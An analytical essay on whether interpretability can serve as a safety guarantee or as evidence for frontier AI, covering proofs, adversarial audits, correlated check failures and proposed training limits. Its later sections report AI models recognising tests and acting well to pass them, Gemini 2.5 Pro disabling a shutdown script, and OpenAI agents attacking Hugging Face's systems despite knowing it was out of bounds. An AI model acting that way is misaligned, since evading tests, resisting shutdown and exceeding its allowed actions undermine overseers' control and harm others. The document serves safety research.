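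These transformers had no perceptrons, but later work covers one case. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network's perceptron layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies one thin strip of that area. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such approximations, so the paper's proof covers the layer's output on all inputs without trying them one by one. The proof takes time proportional to the number of parameters.

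### Worst cases that never happen

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. One of its reasons, visible in the table, is that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. The proof has to treat whatever the explanation leaves out as an error term and assume that each error takes its worst possible value.

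These errors build up. In the one-layer transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. One simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of this table. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. If each layer of a 50-layer network could at worst double the error it received, the layers would multiply the error bound by about 10¹⁵, even if the errors nearly always cancelled in practice.

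ARC's other reason is that it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because the digits look random, but nobody can prove it. Networks raise the same problem. Suppose one neuron detects small curves and passes its signal to another that detects larger ones. A proof of how the second neuron behaves would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal. Researchers who study circuits normally assume that no such neuron exists unless they have found one.

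ARC prefers estimates to proofs because someone making an estimate can assume there is no such structure until it is found. Its estimates for the network that finds the largest number came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but they come with no guarantee.

### Testing an explanation with an adversary

A less demanding check is to have someone try to exploit the explanation. Suppose one network picks out part of an image and another has to classify the image from that part alone. Accurate classifications don't guarantee that the chosen parts are good explanations, because the two networks can cheat by using a code. For example, if pictures of boats and pictures of islands are equally likely to contain sea and sky, the first network could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The second could then classify every picture correctly, even though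 the patches would show no feature that distinguishes boats from islands.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by adding an adversary. The classifier, Arthur, receives a feature of the image from either Merlin, who wants him to get the class right, or Morgana, who wants him to get it wrong. Arthur can't tell which of them sent it, and he may answer "don't know". If he relies on the code, Morgana can show him the sky from a picture of a boat, and he will call it an island. His best response is to stop trusting sea and sky, which forces Merlin to send a feature that only boats have.

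Two measurements show how well this has worked. Completeness is how often Arthur is right when Merlin chooses the feature, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to trick him into the wrong class. Suppose that, against the best possible Morgana, Arthur is wrong with Merlin's feature or tricked by Morgana's on only 2% of images. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's features then completely determine the class within some set containing at least 98% of the images.

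The restriction to that set matters, as an example with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits shows. Class A has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with all the fruits, while class B has six pictures with one fruit each and one with all the fish. If Arthur takes any fish as evidence for A and any fruit as evidence for B, he is right on 12 of the 14 pictures. Yet each fish appears in one picture from each class, so it is worthless as evidence about all 14. It determines the class only among the 12 pictures that show a single object. Another theorem in the paper covers the full dataset, but its guarantee gets weaker the more lopsided the data are in this way.

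*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) notes that completeness and soundness are easy to estimate on test data, whereas measuring directly how informative a feature is requires a model of all the images that could contain it. Finding small informative features is intractable in the worst case, but Wäldchen argues in *Interactive Classification 5* that a heuristic is good enough if we can check afterwards that it worked, just as engineers check a trained network's accuracy on a test set.

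If Morgana, the adversary, is weak, a dishonest classifier will look sound, so Wäldchen suggests that auditors supply their own Morgana. For the guarantee to hold, the auditor needs about as much computing power as the company that built the classifier. A regulator might have enough to audit a hiring system but is unlikely to have enough for a frontier model.

The method also works only with classifiers built for it, and Wäldchen and colleagues tested it on two small datasets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends it from raw pixels to higher-level concepts. In both versions, a good result shows that the features carry information about the class, but it doesn't show how Arthur uses them.

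### Proofs written by AI

AI has made formal proofs about ordinary software much easier to write. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Earlier, people had spent 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, seL4. A small, well-tested program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

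AI can also write the tools for checking networks. Two researchers used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 verification competition. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and was not among the tools that gave wrong answers.

Labour is only part of the obstacle for networks, however. Programmers usually write software in separate pieces and could briefly explain why each piece works, and a proof can follow those explanations. A trained network comes with no such explanations, and without them a proof may be too long for anyone to write or check. If NP and coNP differ, then in any proof system some true properties of networks have no proof of polynomial length.

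Where a short proof exists, AI could help greatly by finding the explanation behind it. If Gross and colleagues' task used lists of 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would have to check about 10³⁶ sequences. Their 34-million-operation proof grows only with the square of the list's length, so it would need about 840 million operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. For deeper networks, an AI would also have to explain why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation of this exists.

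## Whether interpretability can serve as a safety guarantee for frontier systems

Frontier models are far too large for today's verification programs, so their developers need some other reason to call them safe. Interpretability might guarantee that no input in a stated range leads to harm, or it might provide evidence of safety in the form of a search for signs of harm that found none.

### What each claim requires

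| Claim | Kind | Problem to solve | Worst case for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input in this region produces a forbidden output | Guarantee | Certifying a property | coNP-complete |
| No pattern in this patch is a backdoor trigger | Guarantee | Ruling out triggers | As hard as detecting them, which is Σ2p-complete |
| This small circuit matches the network on every input | Guarantee | Finding a small global circuit | Σ2p-complete |
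| This circuit reproduces this answer | Evidence | Finding a quasi-minimal circuit | In P |
| A known internal signal was absent from these runs | Evidence | Calculating the signal on each run | In P |

A guarantee also needs a definition of harm that a program can apply. "The output stays below 1.5" is precise enough to certify, unlike "the answer hurts nobody". A second program could label each output harmful or harmless, but the guarantee would then cover only the harms that program detects.

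Missing one mechanism is enough to make a guarantee fail. The bank's network from an earlier section approves applicants with a high income and a clean record, and also those with savings and a guarantor. Suppose an auditor finds only the first route and reports that nobody with a bad record can get a loan. The report is wrong, because the network approves applicants with a bad record if they have savings and a guarantor. The report still has some value as evidence, because the network refuses 12 of the 16 possible applications with a bad record.

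A valid proof would have exposed the gap. The network approves when h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is at least zero. With a bad record, h₁ is 0, but an auditor who can't explain h₂ has to allow for any value from 0 to 1. The total could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, so the auditor can't rule out approval. An auditor who assumes the unexplained part is harmless no longer has a guarantee.

### Adding up imperfect checks

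A check can provide evidence of safety even if it misses some flaws, and several weak checks can combine into a strong one. Suppose a developer tests a model's behaviour, reads its written reasoning, and looks for suspicious signals in its activations. Suppose also that each check finds a dangerous flaw 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the flaw only once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

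Now suppose one flaw in 20 evades every check. Each check can still detect 90% of all flaws if it misses about 5.3% of the other flaws. But all three together now miss 5% of flaws, 50 times as many as before.

| | Independent errors | One flaw in 20 defeats every check |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that one check misses | 10% | 10% |
| Flaws that all three miss | 0.1% | 5% |
| Flaws that ten such checks all miss | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
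| Chance that a model has a flaw after passing all three, if it was 10% before | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 180 |

Safety checks can fail together when a harmful behaviour needs a trigger that never comes up in testing. The model behaves well, its written reasoning shows nothing harmful, and the components responsible may stay inactive, in which case looking at activations during the same tests adds little. Inspecting the weights could reveal an inactive mechanism, but finding a deliberately hidden backdoor this way can be cryptographically infeasible.

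Real checks also raise false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 2% of harmless models, together they flag almost 6%, and someone has to investigate each of those models.

Developers can estimate these rates by planting flaws and counting how many an auditor finds. To be 95% confident that a method finds at least 90% of such flaws, they need 29 successes in a row. For 99% they need 299, and for 99.9% about 3,000. Even then, the result applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

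### The case for reliable detection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for relying on interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deception because a deceptive model would behave well when tested, and he compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

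The essay reports an experiment in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to identify the flaw. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The experiment shows that these tools can help an audit, but not how often an audit would fail without them.

Amodei also explains how to keep the check independent. Training can teach a model to look aligned, so he compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that engineers hold back from training to measure what a model has learned. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a model on what the tools show. They should also limit how often they scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, because each round leaks a little information about the test. In the example above, these precautions would help keep the third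 check's errors independent of those of the other two.

In the essay, Amodei mostly promises evidence of safety rather than a guarantee. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In places he hopes for more, including that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A high detection rate would not establish that all jailbreaks are blocked, because that claim covers every possible prompt.

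### Two kinds of doubt

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though he once thought it was. He thinks supporters of his earlier view hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own tools. Those tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything, and it is very hard to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because researchers may have missed it.

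Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of high reliability. A commenter pointed to probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, that had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to a new generation of models. But three independent checks, each with a 90% chance of stopping a catastrophe, would together meet his standard, and he values interpretability partly because its errors may differ from those of other methods. He is also unsure how much large numbers of AI researchers might change this assessment.

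Another commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem of missed mechanisms by running only that part, since they would have examined everything in it. But according to one reply, existing explanations accounted for more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they addressed, and according to another, parts that make sense separately could still combine into something unexpected.

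Nanda's objection applies to any method that has to prove a negative. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object specifically to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model through its neurons and circuits. Their May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers compares it to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, about a billion times shorter. They argue that if such a short description captured the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed such a large model. Compression also loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

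A 2023 study has been cited as an example of interpretability's poor track record. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about size is a weaker objection to using interpretability as evidence than to using it as a guarantee. An inspector who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test needs only that fact, not a summary of everything the model does. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a guarantee has to cover the cases that a short explanation leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott see a place for looking inside models, and prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can use these patterns to detect and change traits such as honesty without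 tracing circuits.

### Partial methods with a test attached

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team that has given up on complete reverse-engineering, takes its main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, after which misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

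This is good evidence that partial understanding can correct a misleading safety test. The 8% does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler subtraction, despite years of research on them. The subtraction is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to circuit analysis, so its success supports looking inside models more than it supports the mechanistic programme.

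The DeepMind team draws a similar lesson from its own work. It had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to generalize better to unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. Tracing a circuit to reach the same explanation would have taken much more work.

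*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that, under this approach, interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then have to beat methods that skip it, and that research survives if it scores well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A commenter on the DeepMind post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team partly accepts this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they think such research already attracts more people than its value justifies.

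The pragmatic approach has an advantage for safety assessments because it produces detection rates, but these can be misleading. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only picks up thoughts like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such thoughts but fail against a model that deceived people more subtly.

### What developers rely on now

Anthropic already uses internal inspection in its safety assessments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how strongly various internal states are present. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the tools connected the state to a concrete choice the model made.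 For the belief that it was being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

Here the inspection serves mainly as a warning about how far to trust the behavioural tests. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could measure this as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, by repeating the audit with the awareness suppressed and comparing the results.

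Anthropic words its conclusions as judgements of probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims that severe misalignment which is pervasive but unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments:

- experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely;
- experience with training processes designed to produce it makes it somewhat unlikely;
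- the training that these models actually received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it;
- the company's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it. That is reasonable if the claims would fail for different reasons, but they may not. If earlier models also recognised tests and behaved well in them, the first and fourth claims could both be wrong for that same reason. The same report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

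New information can also weaken such conclusions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". The company had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. That month, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

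OpenAI's researchers have concentrated on the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before answering. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring this reasoning detects misbehaviour effectively today, but that it could become less effective with changes in training or further scaling. They propose tests to track whether it does.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve a benchmark. VandeHei and Allen recount that investigators later read one agent's reasoning and found that the agent had recognised the attack as out of bounds but decided to continue because other agents were doing it. The reasoning was legible, but people read it too late to prevent the attack. There was also so much of it that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

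In the shutdown investigation, Google researchers also preferred to read what the model wrote, partly because methods for examining its internals took a lot of resources to run on a frontier model. The tools in Gemma Scope 2 are meant to find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state.

### Limits tied to understanding

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that further progress in capability should depend on progress in understanding. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare models by perplexity. A model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about one half.

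Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's measure. He also expects current methods of alignment auditing to work less well at that level, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the programs that monitor chains of thought. If log-perplexity kept falling by 0.156 a year, the recent pace Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI's models would pass through that range in about seven weeks.

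The numbers are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln(p) of 900, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, they score 0.69 and 0.53 per token. OpenAI staff replied that companies could easily adjust for this. To do so, they would need a common unit, such as the character.

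More fundamentally, perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them:

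- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards them for solving problems. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
- A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
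- Limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would show more directly when a model had become dangerous, but they don't establish how much understanding should be enough to continue.

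A waiting period avoids that problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a regulator could extend the wait, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

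The waiting period ends on a fixed date unless a regulator extends it, so nobody has to measure how well the system is understood, but the wait doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. In 2025, researchers spent about 12 hours for each output they successfully explained. At that rate, one researcher working eight hours a day could explain about nine outputs in 14 days. AI agents could explain far more, if someone can check their work.

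### How to word a milestone

A milestone must be achievable, and reaching it must be meaningful. Pachocki's example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, specifies a tool but no level of performance. Developers could build the tool and proceed even if it missed half the problems it was supposed to find.

The milestone "Developers can show that no input makes the model deceive its users" has the opposite fault. It covers every input, and even much simpler claims of this kind are coNP-hard to verify in the worst case. Developers bound by it might never resume, or they might decide that passing a great many tests was close enough, and so treat a local claim as a global one.

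The complexity results suggest basing milestones on how well a developer can find problems. A harmful input is quick to confirm once someone finds it, but it is not quick to confirm that none exists. A developer can measure how often its methods find flaws that are known to be there. For example, a milestone might require an outside team to examine 300 copies of a model, each with a different hidden behaviour, and find all 300 behaviours. That would show with 95% confidence that the team finds at least 99% of such behaviours. The worst-case theorems don't rule this out, because the team only has to find a sample of flaws, not every possible one.

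Several details would matter:

- The 300 copies should be mixed with unaltered ones, or a team could pass by reporting a flaw every time.
- The score should count flaws that all the methods missed together, because separate detection rates don't reveal shared failures.
- The milestone should not ask for the smallest circuit or a complete explanation. The first is hard to find in the worst case, and neither is necessary for finding a flaw.
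- Inspectors should have records of the training as well as the finished weights, because the weights alone may not reveal a well-hidden backdoor.
- Developers should not train the model against the inspection methods, for the reason Amodei gave.

Under a limit on training, developers have to meet the milestone before they train the more capable model, so they can measure detection rates only on models below the limit. They could test several generations and look at the trend. If the same methods found 99% of planted flaws in one model, 97% in the next and 91% in the third, passing the milestone on the first would be a poor reason to train more capable ones.

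Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. He would rather limit computing power directly or delay the use of new models. A test with planted flaws would only partly meet his objection. It could give strong evidence about artificial flaws in existing models, but the decision to resume depends on natural flaws in a model that doesn't exist yet.
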